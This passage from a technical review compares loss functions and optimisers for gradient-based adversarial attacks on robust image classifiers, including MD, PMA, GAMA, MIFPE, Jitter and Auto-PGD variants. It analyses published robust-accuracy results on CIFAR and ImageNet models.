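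Antoniou and colleagues may also have run MD with a poor setting. They describe its first stage as half the run, or 50 steps, whereas Ma and colleagues recommend 20. Xie and colleagues later compared the two attacks using a 25-step first stage and one run. MD was stronger than switching on 18 of 29 newer models, weaker on 10 and tied on one. It was stronger on 15 of the 18 CIFAR models but weaker on 8 of the 11 ImageNet models. The step sizes may have differed, and many of the gaps are tiny. I would not put much weight on either ranking, but together they make it hard to say that switching is generally better.

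### Rebalancing without a switch

An experiment could separate the two explanations by balancing the margin's two halves at every step without ever changing the loss. The attack would compute the gradients of zₘ and −zₜ separately, scale them to the same overall size, add them and take a sign step. It would need MD's step schedule, and the test networks should include the four with high imbalance. If this attack recovered most of MD's advantage over the whole margin, imbalance would be the better explanation. If it recovered little, and switching from cross-entropy to the margin recovered a lot, the switch would be the better explanation. Nobody seems to have published this test.

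The 20-step attacks on zₘ alone never switch between the halves of the margin, yet they beat the whole margin on all four unusual networks, so switching cannot fully explain the gain from splitting there. These attacks show that zₘ is a better loss than the margin for those networks. They drop one half instead of balancing the two, so they don't show whether equal weights would have been enough.

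Xie and colleagues varied the weights directly, but for the probability margin and on other networks. They maximised βpₘ − pₜ on three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet models, holding β constant during each run at a value between 0.5 and 1.5. The best β lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points compared with equal weights. On the same six models, their Probability Margin Attack, which uses MD's two stages with probabilities, lowered it by 0.52 to 0.79 points. If the imbalance explanation is right and the true class's half dominates, giving the wrong class more weight should help, but a β of 1.5 weakened the attack on every model.

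That counts against imbalance as the reason for the two-stage gain on these six models. Imbalance may still explain the gain on the networks that Ma and colleagues had in mind, where the halves may differ by much more than a factor of 1.5. A constant β also cannot follow an imbalance that varies from image to image, and it causes a problem at the end of the run because βpₘ − pₜ no longer changes sign exactly where the classifier errs.

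## What have other added terms and combined losses shown?

GAMA drops its added term after a quarter of the run, but several other attacks keep theirs to the end, where these terms may favour a correctly classified image over a misclassified one. Some added terms limit the size of the change to the image, some vary the search, and some take gradients from another layer or network.

### Penalties on the size of the change

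Carlini and Wagner's attack, which gave the margin loss its other name, includes the size of the change in the loss. In its best-known form, written here for an untargeted attack, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(0, zₜ − zₘ)

where δ is the change to the picture, ‖δ‖ its straight-line length and c a positive weight. This is a different problem from the one PGD addresses. Rony (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, distinguishes attacks that look for the smallest successful change from attacks that look for the worst loss within a fixed region. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change. An evaluator can still estimate robust accuracy at a given ε, by counting the pictures for which the attack found no successful change within ε.

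The penalty on the size of the change stays in the objective throughout the attack, and a poor choice of c can make the attack fail. Suppose δ is a single number, the true class's lead is 1 − δ, and the attack minimises δ² + c·max(1 − δ, 0). With c = 1, this sum is lowest at δ = 0.5, where the classifier is still right. With c = 2 or more, it is lowest at δ = 1, where the lead disappears. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for a suitable c. An ablation could hardly test whether the penalty strengthens the attack, because without it nothing would keep the change small.

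Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, use a penalty that is zero for every allowed picture. They minimise

w · L + (1 − w) · Σ o²

where L is a loss that falls to zero when the attack succeeds, and o is the amount by which a pixel value overshoots its allowed interval. Their complaint about PGD is that its gradient takes no account of the projection. The gradient may keep pushing towards pictures outside the ball while the errors inside it lie in another direction. In Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD), the picture may leave the ball. The attack halves w whenever the picture is beyond a certain threshold, and the threshold gradually shrinks towards ε. At each step, the attack tests a copy that it has rounded to whole brightness levels and clipped back into the ball, so every success it records is a legitimate one.

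This penalty's weight grows during the run instead of fading. Because the penalty is zero throughout the ball, it affects only the path the search takes, not which allowed image scores best.

With the same classification loss, CGD found on average 0.3 to 1.3% more adversarial pictures than Auto-PGD. On one CIFAR-10 model at ε = 16/255, it broke about 199 pictures in 10,000 that Auto-PGD missed, but missed 165 that Auto-PGD broke. How much the penalty contributes to CGD's gain is unknown. CGD also replaces sign steps with Adam, an optimiser that uses the sizes of the gradients, and Lin and colleagues tuned the starting threshold for each defence. Yang and colleagues got a similar gain without a penalty by combining raw gradients with an unclipped copy of the change.

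### A loss for reaching one particular class

Lin and colleagues also changed the classification loss, and here they did isolate the change. Their main attacks are targeted, so an attack succeeds only if the classifier chooses a given class k. The usual targeted margin loss compares k with the highest of the other classes. In some failed runs, two other classes took turns in first place: the attack pushed one down, the other rose, and k never reached the top. The Minimal Difference loss instead adds up the leads of all the classes above k:

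Σᵢ max(0, zᵢ − zₖ)

A constant of 10⁻¹⁵ inside the brackets handles ties. Suppose k has a logit of 1 and the other classes have logits of 3, 2 and 0.5. The margin loss pushes down only the class at 3. The Minimal Difference loss pushes down the classes at 3 and 2 equally, pushes k up twice as hard, and ignores the class at 0.5. Once only one class remains above k, its gradient has the same direction as the margin loss's, so the extra pushes disappear without a schedule. The loss reaches its minimum only when the attack has succeeded.

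With Auto-PGD at ε = 16/255, this loss found on average 0.6 to 4.5% more adversarial pictures than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss, depending on which of seven CIFAR-10 models it attacked. On the model with the 199 and 165 pictures, it succeeded on 363 pictures where the margin loss failed, and failed on 86 where the margin loss succeeded. The predicted class also switched back and forth less often, which supports the proposed mechanism.

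This is good evidence about targeted attacks, but it has little bearing on robust accuracy. An untargeted attack needs only one wrong class to overtake the true class, so it doesn't have to move a chosen class past several others. For their untargeted attack, Lin and colleagues replace the Minimal Difference loss with max(0, zₜ − zₘ), which gives the same sign steps as the ordinary margin loss until the attack succeeds.

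### Jitter: rescaling, distance and noise

*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* introduced Jitter, a loss meant to send untargeted attacks towards a wider range of classes. At each step, the attack

1. divides the logits by the largest absolute logit, multiplies them by 10 and applies softmax;
2. adds random Gaussian noise to the resulting probabilities;
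3. maximises their straight-line distance from the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class.

After the first success, the attack also divides the loss by the size of the change to the image, and keeps a new image only if the classifier still gets it wrong. This stage can't affect robust accuracy, but it makes the changes smaller. Their average length was 0.19, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the standard losses.

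The paper adds the other parts one at a time on a single CIFAR-10 model defended with manifold regularisation. All the attacks use Auto-PGD.

| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34 |
| Cross-entropy on rescaled logits | 18.29 |
| Distance on rescaled logits | 18.13 |
| Distance on rescaled logits, with noise | 7.54 |

Rescaling accounts for 34.05 points of the drop, noise for 10.59, and the change from cross-entropy to distance for only 0.16. But this model has almost no real robustness (its accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.35%), so the sizes of these effects may differ in more robust models.

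Like MIFPE's, Jitter's rescaling changes how strongly the attack pushes towards each wrong class relative to the others. Because the divisor depends on the image, it also affects the direction of the steps. Adding 10 to each logit in (3, 2, 1) changes neither the prediction nor the model's probabilities, but it raises the rescaled cross-entropy from 0.04 to 0.52. An attack can therefore increase this loss by raising all the logits equally, which brings it no closer to changing the prediction.

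The noise changes how strongly the attack pushes each class's probability. In the distance loss, the weight on the gradient of a wrong class's probability is proportional to that probability plus its noise. For a class with a probability of 0.02 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise usually outweighs the probability, so the attack pushes the probability up at some steps and down at others. Noise in cross-entropy would only multiply the whole gradient by a number, because cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability. Jitter's designers found that adding noise to cross-entropy did not help.

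Results on a second model, trained to keep pictures far from the decision boundary, give some support for adding noise. Jitter beat the same loss without noise by more than three points and caused errors between many more pairs of classes. The designers also plotted the margin along the straight line from the clean picture to the altered one. The average picture crossed the decision boundary 63% of the way along under Jitter, compared with 42% under cross-entropy. They infer that noise makes the attack explore directions that seem poor at first. But the part of Jitter that shrinks successful changes also moves the crossing point towards the end of the line, which could explain much of the difference.

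Jitter beat cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 19 models. On the 15 models without unusual logits or gradients, its lead over the best of the three was 0.11 to 1.34 points, with a median of about half a point. The paper doesn't show how much of these leads came from rescaling and how much from noise. The amount of noise also varied, because the designers chose it for each model from five values, including zero.

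Results for MIFPE suggest that rescaling may be enough on some of these models. Robust accuracy under MIFPE, which adds no noise, was 0.92 points lower than under Jitter on the fast adversarial training model and 0.63 points lower on the hypersphere model. The attacks used different optimisers, but both took 100 steps, and cross-entropy gave nearly the same results in both papers.

Jitter's noise lasts until the attack succeeds. For a cleaner test of a temporary addition, Al-Najjar and Jelasity extended their attack that starts with cross-entropy and continues with DLR. In the extended version, a few early steps of the main loop maximise the negative of the targeted DLR loss, with the tenth-ranked class k as the target. While the classifier is right, that is

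(zₜ − zₖ) / (zₜ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

They describe this as pushing the picture away from class k. Algebraically, the ratio also rises when the third- and fourth-ranked logits rise and when the true class's logit falls, so the early steps promote wrong classes that plain DLR would ignore or push down. The attack then returns to ordinary DLR, so its final objective is unchanged.

The extra steps lowered robust accuracy on all 12 models, by 0.03 to 0.41 percentage points, without increasing the total number of steps. Some of these drops amount to only a few images, but nothing else changed between the two versions. The result fits the view that attacks work better when they account for several wrong classes early and focus on one later.

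### Help from another network or layer

Some attacks add information that the classifier's output does not provide. The Guided Projected Gradient Attack uses a second network, called a surrogate model, to guide its search. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) designed its "match and deceive" loss for networks whose own gradients are unreliable for attacks, a problem called gradient masking. They identify label smoothing during adversarial training as one possible cause. They report that the guided attack needs no random restarts, long runs or step-size tuning, and that it can make AutoAttack faster.

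Ma and colleagues also studied label smoothing, but they attributed misleading gradients to an imbalance between the two terms of the margin loss. If an attack succeeded when guided by a surrogate model, that would suggest that the network's own gradients were misleading, but it would not show whether imbalance or something else was the cause.

In 2021, Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT*, took the extra gradients from inside the network under attack. They attach a small classifier to an intermediate layer and train it while keeping the original network fixed. This gives a second set of logits, z′. The attack then maximises cross-entropy on the blend

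(1 − β) · z/Δ + β · z′/Δ′

where Δ and Δ′ are the true class's leads in the two sets of logits. (The paper's printed algorithm swaps the two weights.) With β = 0, only the rescaled output logits remain, and the loss has the same formula as MIFPE with T = 1, which Yu and Xu presented separately in 2023.

Whenever the intermediate classifier makes an error, the attack drops the extra term, which contains that classifier's logits, and uses only the output. If the classifier never makes an error, the term stays for the whole run.

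The proposed mechanism is that wrong features in an early layer cause further errors in later layers. To support this, Yu and colleagues attacked single intermediate layers of seven defended networks and found that the final output was often wrong too. This shows that intermediate layers can provide useful gradients, but not that using them improves on a good attack on the output.

The ablation covers all 16 combinations of four components: the intermediate layer, the rescaled loss, a steadily shrinking step size and separate runs for each target class. Adding the layer always produced the largest average drop in accuracy across 14 defences. However, a few defences that collapse completely can dominate such an average. The number of defences on which the attack beat AutoAttack gives a different ranking:

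| Version of LAFEAT | Defences on which it beat AutoAttack, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| All four components | 14 |
| Without the intermediate layer | 9 |
| Without separate targets | 8 |
| Without the rescaled loss | 7 |
| Without the shrinking step size | 7 |

Removing the layer did the least harm by this count. Using the layer also means trying several values of β, each in its own run, so some of its benefit may come from the extra attempts.

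Another test used two networks with ordinary adversarial training. LAFEAT reduced one network's accuracy to 41.21% without using its intermediate layers and to 41.05% with them. The other network had also received adversarial training at its intermediate layers, and its accuracy fell to 41.50% and 41.26%, respectively. Using the intermediate layers therefore lowered accuracy by a further 0.16 and 0.24 points, while the rest of LAFEAT accounted for more than 5.6 points of the improvement over PGD on each network.

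The layers may matter more on unusual defences. The full attack beat AutoAttack by 0.06 to 0.16 points on 12 fairly conventional CIFAR-10 defences, but by up to 2.26 points on the other eight. These comparisons are between whole attacks, so they don't measure what the layers contribute.

### Several losses at once

An attack can also maximise several complete losses together. Antoniou and colleagues gained little from a fixed weighted sum of cross-entropy and the margin loss. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, let the weights change at every step and allow the attack to alter several copies of a picture at once. For losses f₁ to fₘ and altered copies x₁ to x_K, the attack maximises

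−μ log Σᵢ [1 / Σₖ exp(fᵢ(xₖ)/μ)]

where μ is a positive smoothing constant. Roughly, the formula takes the highest value each loss reaches on any copy, then tries to raise the lowest of these values. Different copies can therefore specialise in different losses.

With one copy, the gradient is a weighted average of the separate loss gradients, with weights proportional to exp(−fᵢ/μ), so the lowest loss gets the largest weight. At the logits (3, 2, 1), for example, cross-entropy is 0.41, the margin loss is −1 and DLR is −0.5. With μ = 1, the margin loss gets 54% of the weight, DLR 33% and cross-entropy 13%. Doubling the logits raises the margin loss's share to 75%.

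The printed formula does not put the losses on a common scale, so some may have little effect. Four of the full attack's eight losses come from automated searches, and one of these sums exp(10pᵢ/p₁) over the classes, where p₁ is the highest probability. The most probable class alone adds about 22,000 to this sum, while most of the other losses are usually within a few units of zero. Unless μ is in the thousands or the code rescales the losses, this loss gets practically no weight.

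In the best test of joint optimisation, Guo and colleagues compared it with the pooled successes of eight separate Auto-PGD runs, one for each of the same losses. The joint attack, using five copies of each picture instead of eight, came within 0.20 points of the pooled result on all 17 models, ahead on ten and behind on seven. With a single copy and about an eighth of the gradient computations, it was between 0.05 points better and 0.50 points worse. Joint optimisation therefore saves computation but does not find noticeably more errors.

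The choice of losses made a much larger difference. The next table gives robust accuracy (100 minus the reported success rate) for four models. Every attack took 50 steps and altered one copy.

| Model | CE alone | CE, margin and DLR | Three searched losses | All eight losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet 1 | 68.57 | 68.81 | 66.49 | 66.67 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet 2 | 68.11 | 68.37 | 66.09 | 66.28 |
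| CIFAR-10, WideResNet 3 | 69.55 | 69.77 | 66.97 | 67.21 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet | 40.98 | 41.18 | 39.14 | 39.24 |

Combining the three standard losses made the attack slightly weaker than cross-entropy alone on all four models. Replacing them with three losses found by search strengthened it by 2.04 to 2.80 points. Those three also produced a stronger attack than all eight losses together, so the extra losses seem to have weakened the attack when there was only one copy. A combined attack uses all its losses until the end, unlike an attack that switches from cross-entropy to the margin loss.

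To see which losses complement each other, Guo and colleagues examined the copies that contributed most to raising the losses. After putting the losses on a common scale, they counted a copy as effective for a loss if it reached at least three quarters of that loss's highest value among the copies. About 61% of these copies on CIFAR-10 and 58% on ImageNet were effective for all eight losses, so conflict between the losses was fairly low. Where copies were effective for only some losses, the most common patterns separated two of the searched losses from the other six: cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR, a boosted form of cross-entropy and two other searched losses.

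The paper does not discuss the reason for this division, but the formulas suggest one. As printed, the two losses in the smaller group do not include the true class. They rise as the output becomes more even, whichever class is ahead, and are highest when all the classes tie. Raising them therefore reduces the true class's lead while the classifier is right, but after an error it would pull the picture back towards a tie.

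Even so, one of these two losses gave the strongest of the eight separate attacks on 8 of the 17 models, presumably because some of the attack's intermediate steps produced misclassified inputs.

The successful trio takes one loss from the smaller group and two from the larger, and Guo and colleagues regard its results as confirmation that the groupings are useful. But on every model, the best of the eight separate attacks used one of the searched losses, so the trio may have won because its members were individually strong rather than because they complemented each other. A fairer test would compare the trio with three equally strong losses from a single group, and with its best member run alone.

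## Do the gains hold on newer models and with stronger optimisers?

Sriramanan, Antoniou, Ma and their colleagues tested their attacks mainly on older networks, and each group chose which attacks to compare with its own. In 2024, Xie and colleagues compared several of these ideas on 29 models then at the top of RobustBench, but they left out GAMA.

### Complete attacks on 29 models

Xie and colleagues' own attack, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), applies MD's two stages to the probability margin loss, with 25 steps in the first stage and 75 in the second. They got their best results from a single run, in which the first stage maximises −pₜ, which amounts to using cross-entropy. As tested, PMA therefore switches from cross-entropy to the probability margin loss.

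Here are five of the 29 models, with robust accuracy in per cent. The "Mixing" models combine the outputs of a standard classifier and a robust one.

| Model | PGD, probability margin | Loss switching | PGD, MIFPE | MD | PMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 68.10 | 67.46 | 67.51 | 67.42 | 67.33 | 67.31 |
| CIFAR-10, Mixing | 69.49 | 68.98 | 68.96 | 68.59 | 68.43 | 68.06 |
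| CIFAR-100, XCiT-M12 | 35.16 | 34.48 | 34.43 | 34.48 | 34.33 | 34.20 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 48.28 | 47.89 | 47.95 | 48.18 | 47.70 | 47.60 |
| ImageNet, Mixing | 59.20 | 59.29 | 62.53 | 58.69 | 58.65 | 58.31 |

PMA was stronger than every other 100-step attack on all 29 models, but only by 0.01 to 0.19 points. On the CIFAR models, that is a difference of one to 16 images. A lead on every model is unlikely to be due to chance, though tuning may account for some of it, because Xie and colleagues chose the length of the first stage on six of these models. On one of the six, PMA beat MD with 71.10% against 71.14%, and a first stage of 20 or 30 steps would have produced a tie.

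Loss switching and MIFPE came within 0.19 points of each other on 28 of the 29 models. This is evidence against the idea that the switch itself is essential, because MIFPE uses the same formula throughout.

The exception is the ImageNet Mixing model, where MIFPE left robust accuracy 3.24 points higher than switching did. Xie and colleagues do not explain this failure. Cross-entropy does even worse on that model, leaving robust accuracy at 67.55% under PGD, compared with 59.79% for the logit margin. On the other ten ImageNet models, those two losses differ by at most 1.4 points. MIFPE is cross-entropy on rescaled logits, so it probably has the same problem, which rescaling only partly fixes.

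### The loss or the stages?

PMA differs from PGD with the logit margin in both its loss and its stages. Xie and colleagues ran all four combinations of loss and stages, so the two effects can be separated. The table gives the average drop in robust accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from their results for each model.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin to probability margin, in one stage | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1.35 |
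| Logit margin to probability margin, in two stages | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| One stage to two, with the logit margin | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.70 |
| One stage to two, with the probability margin | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Most of PMA's strength comes from its two stages. The probability margin's large advantage on ImageNet mostly disappears once both losses have a first stage, so using the probability margin and adding a first stage seem to fix much the same problem. This fits the view that early steps should push up several wrong classes. The probability margin does this a little throughout the run, and a first stage on −pₜ does it more fully. However, the two-stage attacks also raise the step size again at step 25, which could account for part of their gain.

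PMA's average lead over MD on ImageNet was 0.27 points, but it ranged from 0.38 to 0.55 points on five networks from one source paper and from 0.04 to 0.19 on the other six. Loss switching also beat MD on those five. PMA and switching both begin with cross-entropy steps, whereas a single run of MD appears to begin by lowering the true class's logit without regard to the other classes. The first loss may therefore matter more than the last on these five networks.

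The length of the first stage hardly matters. On the six models used for tuning, changing it from 15 to 30 steps moved robust accuracy by at most 0.07 points. Splitting the 100 steps among five runs weakened the attack more, raising robust accuracy by 0.23 to 0.46 points.

The ranking also held on a different set of images. Xie and colleagues drew 10,000 images from a collection of captioned web photographs and counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's original prediction. PMA was the strongest single attack on all five ImageNet networks they tested, by 0.08 to 0.38 points.

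### Other optimisers

Changing the optimiser had a much larger effect on the ranking of the attacks. Xie and colleagues replaced sign steps with Adam on six models and used a tanh function to keep the change to the image within the limit. Every attack became weaker. Robust accuracy rose by 0.72 to 1.21 points under loss switching and by 2.28 to 6.47 points under PMA. With Adam, loss switching was the strongest attack on all six models, and PMA was weaker than a single-stage attack using the same loss.

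Xie and colleagues nevertheless write that the probability margin, as used in PMA, was consistently superior in this test. Their figures support only the narrower claim that, in a single stage, it still beat cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on all six models.

The cause of PMA's collapse isn't clear. The slope of tanh is almost zero near the limits, so a first stage that pushes pixels there could leave the second stage with little gradient. But loss switching should have the same problem, so the cause may be an implementation detail.

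A more elaborate optimiser did not match the gain from a better loss either. At 100 steps on the WideResNet-28-10 in the first table, Yamamura and colleagues' conjugate-gradient attack left accuracy at 68.26%, compared with 68.18% for Auto-PGD with the logit margin and 67.33% for PMA.

### One gradient from another loss

Al-Najjar and Jelasity made a much smaller change, taking only Auto-PGD's first gradient from a different loss. Their variant A starts with cross-entropy and continues with DLR, and variant B does the reverse. On the same WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy was:

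| First gradient | Cross-entropy in the main loop | DLR in the main loop |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28 | 67.67 (variant A) |
| DLR | 69.55 (variant B) | 68.23 |

Variant B is weaker than variant A mostly because it uses the weaker loss, cross-entropy, in its main phase. Al-Najjar and Jelasity take this weakness as confirmation that cross-entropy belongs at the start and DLR in the main phase. A fairer comparison keeps the main loss fixed and changes only the first gradient, and by that comparison both variants help. On all eight networks tested with both variants, variant B beat cross-entropy by 0.33 to 1.05 points, about as much as variant A gained over DLR.

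Starts other than cross-entropy can therefore be useful too, and the two variants may work for opposite reasons. DLR concentrates on the leading wrong class, so it could gain from one step that takes the other wrong classes into account, while cross-entropy spreads its effect across the wrong classes and could gain from focusing on one of them early.

A black-box experiment offers some support for the second half of this explanation. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) describes a method that fixes the leading wrong class as the target early in a random search. This raised the success rate against a ResNet-50 from 85.0% to 98.0% with cross-entropy, but left it at 98.7% with the margin loss, which already follows the leading wrong class. The search uses no gradients, so the result is only an analogy for gradient-based attacks.

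If the first phase really is a single gradient, its influence is surprisingly large, although a first step of 2ε does send almost every pixel to one end of its interval. The paper describes the phase as one loop that averages gradients over repeated passes, which matters only for classifiers with random components. It doesn't link to code, but the version of Auto-PGD in Torchattacks, an open-source attack library, defaults to one forward and one backward pass.

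Xie and colleagues attacked four of the same networks, so the single gradient can be compared with a full first stage. The two groups' baselines agree closely (first two columns of numbers).

| Network | Auto-PGD with DLR (Xie) | Auto-PGD with DLR (Al-Najjar) | Variant A | Variant A+ | Loss switching | PMA | Targeted Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 68.17 | 68.23 | 67.67 | 67.44 | 67.46 | 67.33 | 67.29 |
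| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.60 | 71.61 | 71.01 | 70.74 | 70.87 | 70.67 | 70.73 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 39.60 | 39.59 | 39.00 | 38.94 | 39.07 | 38.92 | 38.81 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 43.84 | 43.92 | 43.14 | 42.88 | 43.00 | 42.83 | 42.70 |

Variant A improves on its DLR baseline by 0.56 to 0.78 points. Loss switching, which has a long cross-entropy stage, improves on the same baseline by 0.53 to 0.84 points. Most of the benefit of a long first stage might therefore come from its first direction. However, the two methods use different optimisers and final losses, and variant A may contain more than one cross-entropy step.

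Variant A+ adds the few early steps that push away from the tenth-ranked class, which on CIFAR-10 is the least likely class. Suppose the true class has a logit of 5, the next three classes have 3, 2 and 1, and the tenth has −2. The loss for these steps, the negative of targeted DLR, is 7/3.5, or 2. Its gradient lowers the true and tenth classes and raises the third and fourth, with equal weight on all four. Lowering the tenth class doesn't help the attack by itself, so any benefit must come from the other three changes.

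These steps end when the choice of tenth class settles. The attack tracks the share of images in a batch whose tenth class is unchanged from the previous step, and ends these steps at the first large jump in that share. It then uses the same number of these steps for every later batch.

### When the optimiser relies on the loss value

Auto-PGD stores the highest loss value so far, along with the image and gradient that produced it. In Torchattacks' code, the first stored value comes from the gradient computation before the loop. If variant A then switches from cross-entropy to DLR without recomputing that value, the stored value is a cross-entropy and therefore above zero. Croce and Hein note that DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is correct, so no later step can exceed the stored value until the attack succeeds.

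Judging from the code, Auto-PGD would register no improvement and halve the step size at least at every second checkpoint. Each time, it would return to the starting image and reuse the stored cross-entropy gradient. A 100-step run has eight checkpoints, so it would split into several shorter runs from the same start, none longer than 41 steps.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity say they otherwise "keep APGD unchanged" and do not mention resetting the stored value. If they left it in place, variant A's gain could come partly from these repeated attempts. The early steps of variant A+ would cause the same problem, since their loss is also positive while the classifier is right. Variant B avoids this problem because any cross-entropy value exceeds the stored DLR value and replaces it after one step. Variant B is therefore better evidence that a single gradient can matter.

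MIFPE fits badly with Auto-PGD for a related reason. It rescales the logits to make the gap between the top two always 1, so its value no longer reflects the gap the attack is meant to shrink. An image with logits (5, 2, 1), where the true class is first, has a MIFPE value of 0.49. An image with logits (2.1, 2, 1) has a lower value, 0.31, even though the classifier is much closer to an error. MIFPE's gradient still points in a useful direction, but Auto-PGD would treat the first image as better and return to it.

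This may be why MIFPE was weaker with Auto-PGD than with ordinary PGD on all ten of Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models. The difference was 0.05 to 0.51 points on nine of them and 1.47 on the Mixing model. It can't be the full explanation, because the two optimisers came within 0.05 points of each other on ten of the 11 ImageNet models.

### Cost against strength

PMA comes close to AutoAttack's results in a small fraction of the time. Across the 29 models, robust accuracy measured with PMA ranged from 0.03 points below AutoAttack's figure to 0.37 above, and averaged 0.12 above. On one ImageNet transformer, PMA took 718 seconds, about 3% of AutoAttack's 22,328. PGD with MIFPE took 878 seconds, and the other 100-step attacks took between 688 and 766.

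An attack that matches AutoAttack can still miss errors. Xie and colleagues pooled the successes of 17 attacks on the CIFAR-10 models, and the resulting robust accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's on nine models and 0.99 points below on the Mixing model. A combination of PMA and targeted Auto-PGD beat AutoAttack by 0.02 to 0.15 points on all 29 models, in about a quarter of the time.

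The natural comparison for the hybrid attacks is targeted Auto-PGD, which runs separately for each target class. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10, it took 1,938 seconds, about seven times as long as variant A+, and left robust accuracy 0.15 points lower. The gap in robust accuracy was at most 0.18 points on 11 of the 12 networks and 0.70 points on the twelfth, which was trained on photographs of house numbers.

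The choice of untargeted loss makes little difference when an evaluator also runs targeted attacks. Al-Najjar and Jelasity combined targeted Auto-PGD with each of their untargeted attacks. Replacing cross-entropy with variant A+ in this combination lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points on any of the eight networks they tested with both losses.

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, found similar redundancy within AutoAttack. They tested 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on three robust models and one defence that hides its gradients. On one robust model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy succeeded on 28.6% of images in 74 seconds. Adding targeted Auto-PGD raised success to 32.2% and the total time to 556 seconds. Adding the other two attacks raised the time to 2,449 seconds and broke no more images. On the defence with hidden gradients, however, one of those two, a black-box search,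 raised success from 75.6% to 86.5%. An evaluator who drops this search to save time would miss the kind of failure that changing the loss is unlikely to fix.

Some recent methods speed up attacks without changing the loss. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) keeps Auto-PGD but chooses target classes using more than the classifier's confidence in them. It reports a higher success rate than the previous best attack at five times the speed. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) alternates between the true limit on how much the input may change and a looser one, and tests this on 105 robust models. Changes to other parts of the attack can evidently produce gains as large as those that new losses now produce.

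### What other groups have reproduced

Xie and colleagues independently tested loss switching and MIFPE against PGD with each of three losses: cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin. Loss switching beat all three versions of PGD on all 29 models, and MIFPE did so on 28. The two attacks' advantages therefore extend beyond the networks their designers used. MD also beat all three versions on every model, but its test was not independent because two of its designers, Ma and Huang, also worked on the comparison.

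GAMA had an outside test in 2025, when Yu and colleagues included it among the rivals to T-MIFPE. Their figures for three CIFAR-10 models closely match the originals:

| Defence | GAMA, 2020 | GAMA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training with extra unlabelled data | 59.81 | 59.82 |
| TRADES | 53.29 | 53.38 |
| Fast adversarial training | 43.85 | 43.71 |

GAMA beat cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models. MIFPE usually beat GAMA on CIFAR-10, by 0.1 or 0.2 points, but GAMA beat MIFPE on four of the five models with 100 or more classes, by 0.08 to 0.34 points.

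Under the usual limit, GAMA did worst against neural level sets, the defence whose huge logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. GAMA left the defence with 79.69% accuracy, while the logit margin left it with 40.07%, as expected from the algebra of GAMA's added term.

GAMA also did badly when the limit applied to the L2 norm of the perturbation. It left robust accuracy 4.6 to 8.1 points higher than plain cross-entropy did on all five models. Such a large and consistent gap suggests unsuitable settings more than a weakness of the loss.

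That suspicion is reasonable. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, giving each the same maximum number of forward and backward passes. They scored each implementation by how close it came, over a range of perturbation sizes, to the best result of all the attacks combined. Only a few attacks stood out. Different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results, and the study found five programming errors in the attacks' code. Many existing implementations also return the last image instead of the best one. Because the benchmark ranks whole attacks, it cannot show which loss is best, but it does show that a difference in code could easily be mistaken for a difference in loss.

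The prediction for two classes has also held up. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) rederives the identity and tests it on two kernel-based classifiers. On each classifier, PGD with cross-entropy and PGD with the margin loss gave the same average score over ten random seeds.

No other group seems to have published a test of PMA or the hybrid versions of Auto-PGD yet. The plain probability margin has slightly more evidence behind it, because Sriramanan and colleagues had already found it stronger than the logit margin on one network in 2020.
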